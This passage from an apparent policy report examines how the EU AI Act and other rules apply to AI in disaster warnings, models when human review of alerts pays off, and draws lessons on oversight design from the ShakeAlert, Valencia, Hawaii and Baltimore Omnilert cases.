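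A public flood alert is more like the electricity warning, because it informs people who then decide what to do. AI that tells the town's police that the river is rising is outside, but it is probably inside if a designated road authority lets it close the low-lying road by itself when the gauge reaches 5.2 metres.

The narrow reading may not last, because the European Union changed the definition of a safety component two months after the draft appeared. A component now has a safety function if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property. That fits a flood alert well, whereas the test in the draft is whether the AI protects the infrastructure. The new definition still does not cover a weather service, which runs neither roads nor a water supply. The answer is less clear for a designated water company whose AI warns people downstream before the company releases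 water from a reservoir. Its AI is probably not a safety component under the draft but probably is one under the new definition, so the company would be wise to plan for high-risk status.

Under the Commission's current reading, an AI system that only alerts the public to weather, floods or earthquakes therefore falls outside both entries. Neither entry mentions public alerts, and no court has ruled on whether either one covers such systems.

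### What the Act demands of high-risk systems

The Act calls the supplier the provider and the organisation using the system the deployer. A warning authority is usually the deployer.

| Article | Who must comply | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| 10, data | Provider | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data suited to the place of use; look for harmful bias and correct it |
| 13, transparency | Provider | Give the deployer instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and known risks |
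| 14, human oversight | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, resist automation bias (accepting a machine's output without checking it enough), override it and stop it |
| 15, accuracy | Provider | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and state the accuracy in the instructions |
| 26, use | Deployer | Follow the instructions; assign oversight to trained people with real authority; monitor the system; keep its logs for at least six months |
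| 27, fundamental rights | Public bodies and private providers of public services | Before first use, assess who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what happens if it fails |

None of these articles sets a minimum detection rate. What counts as "appropriate" accuracy for a system with only ten floods on record is still a matter of judgement, and the technical standards that should help define the word are late. Article 27 does not apply to high-risk systems in the critical infrastructure category, so a water company using one does not have to carry out the rights assessment required of an emergency call centre.

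Article 4a, added by the July amendments, applies even to systems that are not high-risk. It allows, but does not require, providers and deployers to process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that could affect people's safety or rights. Strict safeguards apply. An authority may need such data to check whether its alerts work for disabled residents.

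### When the high-risk rules start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union postponed them because standards and national regulators were not ready. Systems listed in Annex III must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

A system already on the market or in service before the rules' start date is exempt until its design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has never changed.

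The exemption applies to a product model as a whole, regardless of when each copy is sold. If a supplier sells the first copy of a call-triage tool in November 2027, a call centre that buys the same unchanged tool in 2029 still has until August 2030 to comply. A buyer who wants the Act's protections earlier has to write them into the contract.

### AI-written text that informs the public

The duty most likely to affect a warning authority today is in Article 50(4), which applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Since 2 August 2026, it has required anyone who uses AI to generate or alter text that informs the public on matters of public interest to disclose that they did so. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 (2026) include the example of an AI-generated message about stormy weather on a meteorological institute's social media profile.

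The institute does not have to add the label if a person has reviewed the text and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The Commission's examples of exempt text include AI-generated safety warnings that a public official approves before they go out, under the responsibility of the civil protection agency.

Someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. Spell-checking, automated review and cursory approval do not count as review. The authority must also publish the name and contact details of the person or position with editorial responsibility.

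The exemption lapses if AI makes a substantive change after the official has signed off. This could easily happen when an authority approves a flood alert in one language and then has AI translate it into five others. The translations would each need either a review or a label. The Commission accepts a reviewed AI translation as exempt, but a duty officer can't review a translation in a language they don't speak.

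The rule covers only published text, meaning text open to a large and indefinite number of people. It would cover an alert sent to every phone in a valley, but not a chatbot's reply to one resident. A different part of Article 50 requires the chatbot's operator to make sure that people know they are dealing with AI.

The duty in Article 50(4) does not depend on the guidelines. When it approved their content on 20 July 2026, the European Commission (2026) said they would apply only after formal adoption, once all the language versions were ready. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

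### Rules outside the EU

In the United States, the main rules for federal agencies come from memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used in the safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, including dams and emergency services. An agency must test such AI before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver.

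Because of the words "principal basis", this test depends more on how staff use a system than the EU's test does. When the National Hurricane Center's forecaster declined to adopt the Google model's Category 5 forecast for Melissa, the model was one source among several. If forecasters routinely issued whatever the model produced, the model would become the principal basis for the warning, even if the software had not changed.

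The agencies that matter most for warnings are the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) for weather, the US Geological Survey (USGS) for earthquakes, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the national alert gateway. Their parent departments publish inventories of AI uses and mark the high-impact ones. A buyer or journalist can look up an individual tool there, though the label reflects the agency's own judgement. The memorandum does not bind states, cities or private companies, and a later administration can replace it without going to Congress.

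WMO sets technical regulations for weather services worldwide, and its member states undertake to do their utmost to follow them. According to WMO's *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings* (2025), its Congress approved a new set on early warning services in October 2025. These regulations are meant to secure the authoritative role of national weather and hydrological services in issuing warnings and to have countries write that role into national law. They place no direct duty on companies that sell or run AI, but the national laws that follow may determine whether those companies can issue alerts.

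The same Congress dealt with AI in separate resolutions. One recognises that considerable challenges remain in using AI to forecast dangerous local weather and river behaviour, and that developers must address these and demonstrate the results before operational use. A town buying a flood model can reasonably ask its supplier for that demonstration, though the resolution gives it no legal right to one.

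Like the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, uses a list. It defines high-impact AI as AI that may significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields such as energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear safety and transport. Operators of such AI must manage its risks, explain its results as far as technically possible, protect users and provide human supervision. The list does not name disaster warnings, but it includes decisions by public bodies that affect citizens, such as those on eligibility for public services. An evacuation order affects citizens at least as much but is a different kind of decision, so it is unclear whether the Act covers it. Operators in doubt can ask the science ministry to confirm whether their system is high-impact.

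### Four systems classified

The EU column below follows the Commission's current reading, and the US column assumes that a federal agency is the user.

| System | EU AI Act | US memorandum M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| River-flood forecast model that advises forecasters | Not high-risk | High-impact if it is a principal basis for warnings |
| Earthquake alert that a phone company sends automatically | Not high-risk | Does not apply to the company |
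| Emergency-call triage tool | High-risk under point 5(d) | Probably high-impact |
| Chatbot that drafts alerts for an official | Not high-risk; Article 50(4) applies to the text | Depends on how far officials rely on the draft |

The flood model keeps its classification only while nobody connects it to dispatch or, at a designated operator, to the control of roads or water. The authority should therefore record the purpose it bought the model for and reassess its classification whenever it adds a connection.

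The earthquake alert is probably not high-risk on an ordinary phone under the rule for AI in regulated products. Phones fall under EU product law as radio equipment, and AI in a regulated product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside body's assessment. The alert could well meet the new definition of a safety component, but under the July amendments, outside assessments do not count if a product needs them only because of radio interference or use of the spectrum. Article 50(4) does not apply either if people wrote the wording in advance and the system only fills in the magnitude and place. The company's main legal question is whether national law allows it to alert the public.

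The triage tool is high-risk even if a call-taker makes every decision. The European Commission treats a tool that only flags possible life-threatening emergencies among queued calls as high-risk, but not one that transcribes calls and picks out keywords without judging how urgent the calls are. A public call centre with a triage tool in service before December 2027 has until August 2030 to comply. In the United States, the memorandum will rarely affect these tools because local governments run most emergency call centres.

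The authority must either properly review each text the chatbot produces or label it. Article 50(2) separately requires the supplier to mark the chatbot's output in a form that software can detect. That duty took effect on 2 December 2026 for products on sale before August 2026.

The EU's classification attaches the most duties to the triage tool, even though a person reviews all its suggestions, and almost none to the earthquake alert, which reaches millions of phones without human review. The Act protects callers from a wrong decision about their own emergency, but it has no category for a wrong or missing alert to a whole town. An authority can fill that gap through procurement. The Commission notes that organisations may choose to buy systems that meet the high-risk requirements even when the law does not oblige them to. The authority would then have to enforce Articles 10 to 15 itself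 as contract terms, without a regulator's backing, and specify what each article means for a flood alert.

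## Deciding when an alert may go out without human approval

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can override and stop a high-risk system, but it does not specify whether they must approve each alert before it goes out. An authority that copies the article into a contract still has to decide this itself, and the answer depends on how soon the danger will arrive and how much harm each kind of mistake would cause.

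### Prior approval, veto window and automatic issue

Under prior approval, no alert goes out until a person approves it. Under a veto window, the alert goes out after a set time unless a person stops it. Under automatic issue, the system sends the alert according to rules people set beforehand, and people review it afterwards.

Prior approval and a veto window differ most when nobody makes a decision, perhaps because the duty officer is on another call or is arguing with a colleague about the wording. Under prior approval the public gets no alert, while under a veto window the alert goes out once the window closes, a few minutes late.

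| Arrangement | If nobody responds | Lead time it suits | Error costs it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | No alert | Many hours or days | A false alarm does serious harm, as when a hospital evacuates for nothing |
| Veto window | Alert goes out late | Minutes to hours | A miss is much worse than a false alarm, but false alarms still matter |
| Automatic issue | Alert goes out at once | Seconds to a few minutes | A false alarm costs people little, as when they shelter under a table |

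### When an alert is worth sending

All three arrangements need a rule for when to alert. Suppose an alert makes the town spend C on closing shops and moving people, and prevents a loss L if a flood comes. If the probability of a flood is p, the alert prevents an average loss of p × L. It is worth sending when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. The town spends C even if no flood comes, so C is also the cost of a false alarm.

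With C = 1 and L = 20, the alert threshold is 5 per cent. The formula given earlier, 1/(1 + 20), leaves out the cost of a correct alert and gives almost the same figure, 4.8 per cent. A threshold this low produces many false alarms, so a human check looks attractive.

### When review pays

Suppose the system proposes an alert at a probability of 30 per cent, with C = 1 and L = 20 as before. A duty officer who reviews such alerts stops 80 per cent of the false alarms and wrongly stops 2 per cent of the correct alerts. Suppose also that protection falls in proportion to the lead time used, so that a review lasting a tenth of the lead time loses a tenth of the protection. Per proposed alert, on average:

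- stopping false alarms saves 0.7 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.56;
- wrongly stopping correct alerts costs 0.3 × 0.02 × 20 = 0.12;
- delaying the other correct alerts costs 0.3 × 0.98 × 20 × f = 5.88f, where f is the share of the lead time that the review uses.

Review therefore pays only if 5.88f is less than 0.44, or if it uses less than about 7.5 per cent of the lead time. That is 4.5 minutes of an hour, but 108 minutes of a day. If people have ten seconds before an earthquake reaches them, it is three-quarters of a second. (A wrongly stopped alert also saves the town the cost of acting on it, but counting this moves the limit only to 7.6 per cent.)

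The limit is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Longest useful review, with one hour of lead time |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5 minutes |
| Probability of 10 per cent | 21 minutes |
| Probability of 60 per cent | 24 seconds |
| L = 5 instead of 20 | 22 minutes |
| Officer stops only 40 per cent of false alarms | 1.6 minutes |
| Officer wrongly stops 10 per cent of correct alerts | Review never pays |

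In this example, even an instant review does more harm than good above a probability of two-thirds, because so few of the proposed alerts are false. An authority could therefore let one system send high-probability alerts automatically and have an officer check the less certain ones.

The gain from review is also small compared with the value of the alert. Without review, the alert in the example is worth 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 1 = 5.3, and an instant review raises this to 5.74. If the officer fails to respond to more than about one request in 13, prior approval is worse than no review. A veto window removes that risk, but it delays every alert that the officer does not release early, so the window should be much shorter than the limit. With an hour of lead time, a two-minute window reduces the alert's value by 0.2, which leaves a little over half of the gain from review.

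The protection an alert provides rarely falls at a constant rate as review delays it. A care home that needs three hours to evacuate loses no protection if review shortens its notice from six hours to four, but it may lose all of it if the notice falls to two. The model also treats the officer's accuracy as fixed, although an officer will usually find less in two minutes of checking than in an hour, and a new forecast may arrive during the review. It leaves out the alerts that an officer sends when the system has proposed nothing, and the bad instructions that an officer corrects.

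The model counts each false alarm separately, although people who have just had one may ignore the next alert. The 80 and 2 per cent figures are also only assumptions. The calculation is most useful for ruling out options. With C = 1 and L = 20, for example, a ten-minute review of an alert with 20 minutes' notice does more harm than good once the probability of a flood is above about 9 per cent, even if the officer never makes a mistake.

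### ShakeAlert, December 2025

ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system that USGS operates for California, Oregon and Washington, has to issue its alerts automatically. In December 2024, a magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck 63 km east of Carson City, Nevada. The system produced its first message 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began (ShakeAlert, 2024). Strong shaking travels at roughly 3.5 km a second, so by then it had covered about 57 of the 63 km to Carson City. If an officer had taken two seconds to approve the message, the shaking would have reached the city before the alert went out.

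A year later, at 8:06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, the same system sent an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City that had not happened. People in the San Francisco Bay Area, some 180 miles away, received phone alerts telling them to drop, cover and hold on, according to KSL's *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error*. KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’* reports that USGS soon cancelled the alert and posted a statement that there had been no earthquake, but that at least one television station had already reported one.

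The explanation took weeks to emerge. On the day, officials knew only that at least four stations had detected shaking. A week later, the director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory said that a faulty power system at one station had contributed (*After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*, Graff, 2025). In the meantime, the operators had temporarily disconnected some of the Nevada stations.

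USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (13 January 2026) attributes the false alert to five stations, based on a preliminary analysis. Three produced false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centres had malfunctioned. The fourth had a faulty seismometer, and the fifth, in a town, picked up local noise. The software has safeguards against such signals, but they "proved insufficient in this case". USGS said it was changing how the software recognises false triggers while keeping the system fast.

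Agreement between stations is good evidence of an earthquake only if the stations fail independently. Here three of the five had the same communications fault, so their combined readings were closer to one independent reading than to three. A rule for automatic alerts should therefore require evidence from sources that do not share a power supply, a data link or a model.

USGS did not mention AI in its explanation, and the scientists Graff quotes blamed faulty equipment and software that failed to discard bad data. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (2026) lists the system's algorithms, two of which use seismic data and one of which uses measurements of ground movement. Nobody has attributed the false alarm to a trained model. The case is therefore evidence about issuing alerts automatically, whether or not the system uses AI. An AI model using data from the same five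 stations could have made the same mistake, and its developers might have found the mistake harder to explain.

One false alert does not show that issuing alerts automatically was the wrong choice. The team behind the MyShake app, which delivers the alerts, counted more than 170 real alerts since 2019, and KQED quotes the operations lead calling this the first "through and through" false one. By the method used earlier for floods, one false alarm in about 171 alerts is consistent with an underlying false alarm ratio of 0.1 to 3 per cent. The false alarm count excludes alerts that went to too many people, which the operations lead said had happened before. It also excludes failures to warn, such as those of Google's automatic alerts in the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey.

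An automatic rule can include a short wait for better data. In August 2026, a laboratory in Chengdu sent its users an alert for a magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Sichuan that turned out to be a 4.7. According to Global Times' *False alarm* (2026), the laboratory's network estimated 7.7 five seconds after the earthquake began, 6.4 a second later and 3.7 a second after that. A rule that held the most extreme alerts until two successive estimates agreed would have prevented this one with a delay of about two seconds. In a real magnitude 7.7 earthquake, that delay would have given the people nearest to it less warning.

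### Valencia, October 2024

On 29 October 2024, floods in the Spanish province of Valencia killed about 230 people. The regional government sent its mass phone alert at 20:11. Most of the victims had already drowned by then, according to Ara's *The head of 112 admits that the Spanish government had already considered*. La Marea's *La jueza de la dana* (2025) reports that the investigating judge, Nuria Ruiz, called the alert notably late and wrong in its content, because many victims died at home, in garages or in the street.

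The most detailed account of the delay comes from Jorge Suárez, the region's deputy director of emergencies. He testified to an inquiry in March 2026, under a legal duty to tell the truth, and the lower house of Spain's parliament published the record (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026). Suárez said he first suggested a mass message at about 17:15, for people trapped on roofs in the towns of Utiel and Requena. He suggested it again when officials began to fear the Forata dam would fail, and drafted a text telling people to go to high ground immediately. The fire service worried that the instruction could cause a stampede.

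The next version told people to stay at home, and staff emailed it to the emergency room at 18:38. It went out 93 minutes later. Suárez and his colleagues had instructions to wait for authorisation from the director of the emergency plan, the regional interior minister Salomé Pradas. Suárez recalled that some officials wanted to tell the mayors first, and set up a video call that no mayor managed to join. Pradas also doubted whether she had the legal power to restrict people's movements. At one point the meeting stopped for about 45 minutes.

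Under the assumptions of the review example, a 93-minute wait would be acceptable only if the danger were about 21 hours away, but water was already in people's houses.

Pradas disputes this account and denies that her requests delayed the alert (Ara, *A senior Emergency Services official claims that Salomé Pradas*, 2025). Suárez himself said he could not know whether an earlier message would have saved lives. Nobody recorded the meeting, because the emergency centre had no procedure for recording, and the official inquiries have not produced an agreed account of events. In June 2026, the regional parliament approved findings that clear the regional government and blame the central one (Qué!, *PP y Vox aprueban en las Cortes Valencianas un dictamen*, 2026). The inquiries in both houses of the national parliament closed without conclusions when the parliamentary term ended (Pellicer Terol,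 *Meses de trabajo sobre la DANA en el Congreso y el Senado*, 2026).

In October 2026, the investigating judge saw clear signs that Pradas and another former official could have prevented deaths in the district of La Torre, according to RTVE's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios* (2026). This assessment is not a verdict. In November, she added that staying indoors was the wrong advice for people on ground floors and in garages, as Marco (2026) reports in *La jueza de la dana dice que faltaron "alertas y comunicaciones precisas*.

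A ten-minute veto window would have helped only in part. The text emailed at 18:38 would have gone out by 18:48 if the officials had failed to decide. But someone who thought the message alarmist could have vetoed it, and without a veto the wrong text would still have gone out. The region could have fixed much of this beforehand by using its plan to settle the wording, the director's legal powers and the mayors' role.

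### Hawaii, January 2018

In Hawaii, human error led to a false alert. On the morning of 13 January 2018, the state's emergency management agency ran a missile drill during a shift change. The recording that opened the drill included both the word "exercise" and the sentence "This is not a drill". The officer at the alert console later wrote that he had believed the attack was real, and he sent the whole state a live warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The day supervisor had misunderstood which shift would run the drill and was not in the room.

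The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone and broadcast networks, investigated Hawaii's false missile alert. One of its officials, McGinnis (2018), told the Senate in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* that nothing in the Hawaii agency's procedures prevented one person from sending a missile alert by mistake. Nobody else on shift thought the attack was real, so requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the false alert. The networks could not have caught the error because they forward alerts within seconds and have no discretion to question them.

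Staff realised the mistake quickly, but their checklist had no step for correcting a false alert. The agency took 13 minutes to deny the attack on social media and 38 minutes to send a correction over the systems that had carried the alert, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. McGinnis announced recommendations that more than one authorised person check any alert affecting a large share of the population, and that corrections go out over the same systems as the original. By then, Hawaii's agency had begun requiring two people to approve each alert, as Fowlkes (2018), also of the FCC, told the House of Representatives in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*.

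In Hawaii, a second approval would in theory have worked because the second officer would have known something the first did not. When both officers are looking at the same screen, a second approval may only add delay. In Valencia, plenty of people were available to consult, but consulting them took too long for the public to be warned in time.

### Governing by rules set beforehand

These failures lend some support to the argument in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don’t?* by Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University. He argues that last-minute human intervention is often too slow and inconsistent, and depends on the same biases and information gaps that the AI was meant to overcome. He wants people to govern the system before it runs, by choosing its data, its objectives and the trade-offs between them. After a failure, he would have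 investigators ask why the designers did not anticipate it. People would still monitor the results, but they would not correct individual outputs.

California has such rules for its earthquake alerts. According to the State of California's *California Earthquake Early Warning*, the MyShake app alerts its users at magnitude 4.5 and weak shaking, while general phone alerts require magnitude 5.0 and light shaking. People who install the app therefore get more alerts, including more for minor shaking, than people who don't. Officials could spend months debating thresholds that nobody could set sensibly in the seconds after an earthquake starts.

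Santoro's article is an opinion piece without data, and its main examples are hypothetical police and security systems. He also argues that if human cues are systematic enough to guide people's decisions, developers can build them into the model. This works for cues that come up often but is much less convincing for a rare one, such as a lock-keeper phoning to say that a tree has blocked the sluice, because the developers may have no past case to learn from.

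Rules that experts set in advance can also fail, and ShakeAlert's did not cover that combination of faults. An officer's mistake usually affects one alert, but a mistake in a rule recurs until somebody notices it. Under Valencia's plan, only the director could authorise a mass alert, and Suárez testified that no technician in Spain would send one without that authorisation. By contrast, his staff could dispatch crews to a forest fire immediately, because a protocol already covered it. The region had not decided in advance what should happen if the director hesitated to approve an alert.

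Rules set in advance make officials accountable only if others can find out what those rules are. After the ShakeAlert false alarm, five members of Congress from California had to write to USGS to ask what safeguards the system had and what criteria it used to issue alerts (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025).

Alerts for dangers that arrive within seconds must follow preset rules because there is no time for a person to approve them. For a river flood, an authority can combine preset rules with human judgment. It should settle in advance everything that does not depend on the particular flood, such as the wording, the legal powers and the order of calls, and leave the officer to judge whether the forecast is believable.

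Authorities can also send a milder message while the review continues. Jitkajornwanich and Kee (2025) propose in *Smart Alerts for Complex Risks* that authorities match each message to the model's confidence, though they have not tested their conceptual framework. A town could automatically tell residents to stay near their phones and keep out of basements, but leave the evacuation order to an officer. The milder message has a lower C, so the same cost-loss rule justifies sending it at a lower probability.

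### A sample authority table

An authority table lists who may send each alert, how long they have and who may cancel it. The table below is for the example town. Its times are based on the assumptions in the review calculation, so another authority would have to work out its own times. Alerts that can go out without review use wording that people approved beforehand.

Cancelling an alert needs its own rule because a wrong cancellation can send people back into danger. If the alert threshold is 5 per cent, an alert is still justified when the probability of a flood has fallen from 30 to 15 per cent. The officer should cancel only when the probability falls below the threshold or the evidence for the alert turns out to be false. If the evidence is false, the officer should not wait for a second signature. Every cancellation goes out over the same channels as the alert. The times in the last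 column run from the moment the officer has the evidence for cancelling.

| Alert | Arrangement | Who decides | Who may cancel, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake, seconds away | Automatic issue | Seismologists, by setting the thresholds and requiring independent stations | Duty seismologist alone, within 2 minutes |
| Dam failure, 15 minutes away | Veto window of 30 seconds | Duty officer | Duty officer, once the dam operator confirms that the dam is sound, within 3 minutes |
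| Flash flood, 1 hour away | Veto window of 2 minutes; automatic issue above a probability of two-thirds | Duty officer | Duty officer with a forecaster's agreement, within 10 minutes; alone if a sensor fault caused the alert, within 3 minutes |
| River flood, 1 day away: advice to prepare | Veto window of 30 minutes | Duty officer | Duty officer with a forecaster's agreement, within 30 minutes |
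| River flood, 1 day away: evacuation order | Prior approval | Head of civil protection; a named deputy after 20 minutes without a decision; the duty officer after 40 | Whoever holds the decision, with a forecaster's agreement, within 30 minutes |
| Any alert an officer starts without a forecast or sensor reading | Prior approval by a second officer, who checks the source separately | Both officers | Either officer alone, within 3 minutes |

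## Specifying and testing human oversight

An authority table gives the duty officer the right to stop a bad alert, but the officer still has to notice that the alert is bad. Organisations often assume that the officer will. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) examines a dozen such assumptions, many of them too optimistic, and calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. The paper's examples mostly concern decisions about individuals, such as benefits, exam grades and policing, but a duty officer reviewing a flood alert faces most of the same difficulties.

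### Why reviewers miss errors

A reviewer who has seen an AI system's answer finds it hard to judge the case independently. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. A weather service therefore can't rely on experience to protect its forecasters from automation bias.

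An authority also cannot rely on a panel that explains the model's reasoning. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case notes. They chose significantly worse when they saw a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. Other research that EDPS cites found that simple explanations made people rely less on AI when the task was hard and something was at stake. Because the findings are mixed, an authority has to test its own screen with and without the explanations. Even a good explanation covers only what the model did with its input, so it may look sensible when the input comes from a gauge that stopped updating six hours ago.

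In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check the machine. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. Her argument is strongest when the reviewer has only the machine's data, and weaker for a river flood, where the reviewer has other evidence.

Some reviewers notice an error and still let it through. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, and its advisers could override the result. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the advisers had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave some of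 them recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias and others recommendations from a system that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

A duty officer has a comparable incentive to approve the system's alerts. If the officer approves a false alert, part of the blame falls on the system, but the officer takes all the blame for wrongly overriding one.

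Policies that rely on human review can also do harm indirectly. EDPS warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly because they expect reviewers to catch its faults, and then blame the reviewer when a fault gets through. It summarises a 2023 proposal by Laux that would require organisations to justify using the system and publish tests of how well its human overseers perform. By contrast, most of the official texts on warnings require a person in the process but set no minimum for how many errors that person must catch.

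### What forecasters add to AI guidance

None of those experiments involved forecasters. The closest evidence in warning work comes from the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, when the National Hurricane Center's forecasters outperformed the models at predicting rapid intensification but not at predicting short-range tracks.

However, the forecasters had the Google output in front of them that season, so nobody knows what they would have forecast without it, or how often it led them to abandon a better judgement. An authority can measure the AI's influence by having officers record their own assessment before they see the AI's, which EDPS suggests for tasks that are not time-sensitive. It can then score the officers' first assessments, the AI's assessments and the final decisions. If the final decisions score worse than the AI's assessments, human review is making the results worse. If officers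 keep abandoning first assessments that were better than the AI's, they have automation bias.

This works for a river flood a day away, but it would use up most of a two-minute veto window. For fast dangers, the authority has to do the comparison in drills. The same method improves a second officer's check, because an officer who assesses the evidence without knowing the first officer's answer isn't swayed by it.

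### Baltimore County, October 2025

Reviewers can also judge an alert correctly and still fail to stop the response. Baltimore County Public Schools, a school district in Maryland, uses Omnilert Gun Detect, an AI system that searches camera footage for firearms. It alerts staff and police instead of the public, but it has the same steps of detection, review and response as a public warning system. The district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that trained safety office staff validate or cancel each alert and call the police only if they validate it. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

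On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice. He had put an empty Doritos bag in his pocket (Griffin, 2025). Omnilert issued an alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, the district's executive director of school safety, a safety manager and a police liaison officer had reviewed the image and cancelled the alert.

At 7:17, the principal reported the same alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first police arrived at 7:23, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon. They had their guns drawn, according to WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. Allen said they handcuffed him, searched him and found only the bag.

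Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and reported the following month. According to The Baltimore Banner's account of the findings, fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened a link in a text message and enlarged the video on a phone, which the inspector general said could make a user overlook the cancellation text. The principal tried to contact safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds.

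Officials told the investigators that administrators had attended in-person training sessions before the system went live. The investigators could not verify this because nobody produced attendance logs, and they found that the district had given no individual training. Bureau of AI's blog post *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police* says that the principal was apparently never trained on the tool.

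The same post says the Inspector General found a failure in the school's delegation of authority, which the district's own account of its rules makes plausible. Only the safety office could validate an alert, but a principal could set off an armed response by phoning an officer who did not know that the office had cancelled the alert. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the Inspector General's finding that the district loses control of an alert once police are involved.

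The Inspector General found no evidence of racial bias, reasoning that the software looks at objects and movement and does not consider race or gender. It had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand. His grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that race played a part, and asks whether the principal would have called the police on white students. The finding is about the software, so it does not answer his question about the principal. It also doesn't fully rule out bias in the software, because a system with no information about race can still make more mistakes about some groups than others. The district would have to compare false alert rates across groups to find out.

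Four students, Allen among them, sued Omnilert, the school system and the police on 17 November 2026. Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*, quotes their claim that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". Several striking details rest only on this lawsuit, and no court has tested them:

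- The system gave a 90 per cent probability that there was a gun, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), written by the organisation representing the students.
- Omnilert's own reviewers looked at the image, missed the mistake and forwarded the alert, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), which summarises The Guardian's report on the complaint.
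- The principal sent the school's police officer a screenshot, and later texted colleagues "It was a bag of chips" with laughing emojis.
- Police handcuffed and searched all four students.

Omnilert has said that it is reviewing the lawsuit and is sorry for the fear the students and their families experienced.

The complaint also says the Inspector General found that more than 99 per cent of the district's Omnilert alerts were false positives. The Baltimore Banner reports a narrower finding, that fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts required contacting the police. The two differ because an alert can correctly detect a gun, such as one on a police officer's belt, and still not require contacting the police. In either case, a displayed probability of 90 per cent would be dangerous unless about nine in ten past alerts with that score had been real.

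The safety office had 11 minutes between cancelling the alert and the principal's call, and the police took another six minutes to arrive. The cancellation had to reach everyone who could act on the alert, and more careful review of the image would have made no difference. Reaching everyone gets harder as the list grows. If each person independently has a 95 per cent chance of noticing a cancellation, the chance that all of them notice is 86 per cent for three people (0.95³) and 46 per cent for 15 (0.95¹⁵).

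The Inspector General recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same format, and hold training twice a year for school executives and police. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all its administrators that November.

Leaving principals off the list could delay a lockdown, because a principal who hears of a real gun within seconds can lock the doors. The district could keep them on the list for this reason and require the police to call the safety office to check an alert's status before sending armed officers. This check would help only if the safety office had someone available to answer the call.

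### Clauses that can pass or fail

A requirement in a contract or operating procedure that "a qualified person shall oversee the system" is almost impossible to breach. EDPS builds on four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024. The reviewer needs a means of intervening, the relevant information, real authority and intentions that fit the role. A contract can't specify intentions, but a warning authority can promise in writing not to discipline an officer for overriding the system in good faith.

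The clauses below are for the example town. The numbers are starting points, and an authority with other dangers or fewer staff will need different ones.

| Clause | Requirement | The authority fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Named authority | The rota names a duty officer and a deputy for every hour, and the officer on duty can stop an alert without asking anyone | Any of 50 randomly chosen hours has no name, or an officer in a drill asks permission first |
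| Training | Officers work through 20 failures of this system before their first shift alone, and again every six months | Anyone on the rota has no dated record of this |
| Staffing | Each shift can handle the busiest hour on record | In a replay of that hour at 3 a.m., any alert goes out unreviewed or late |
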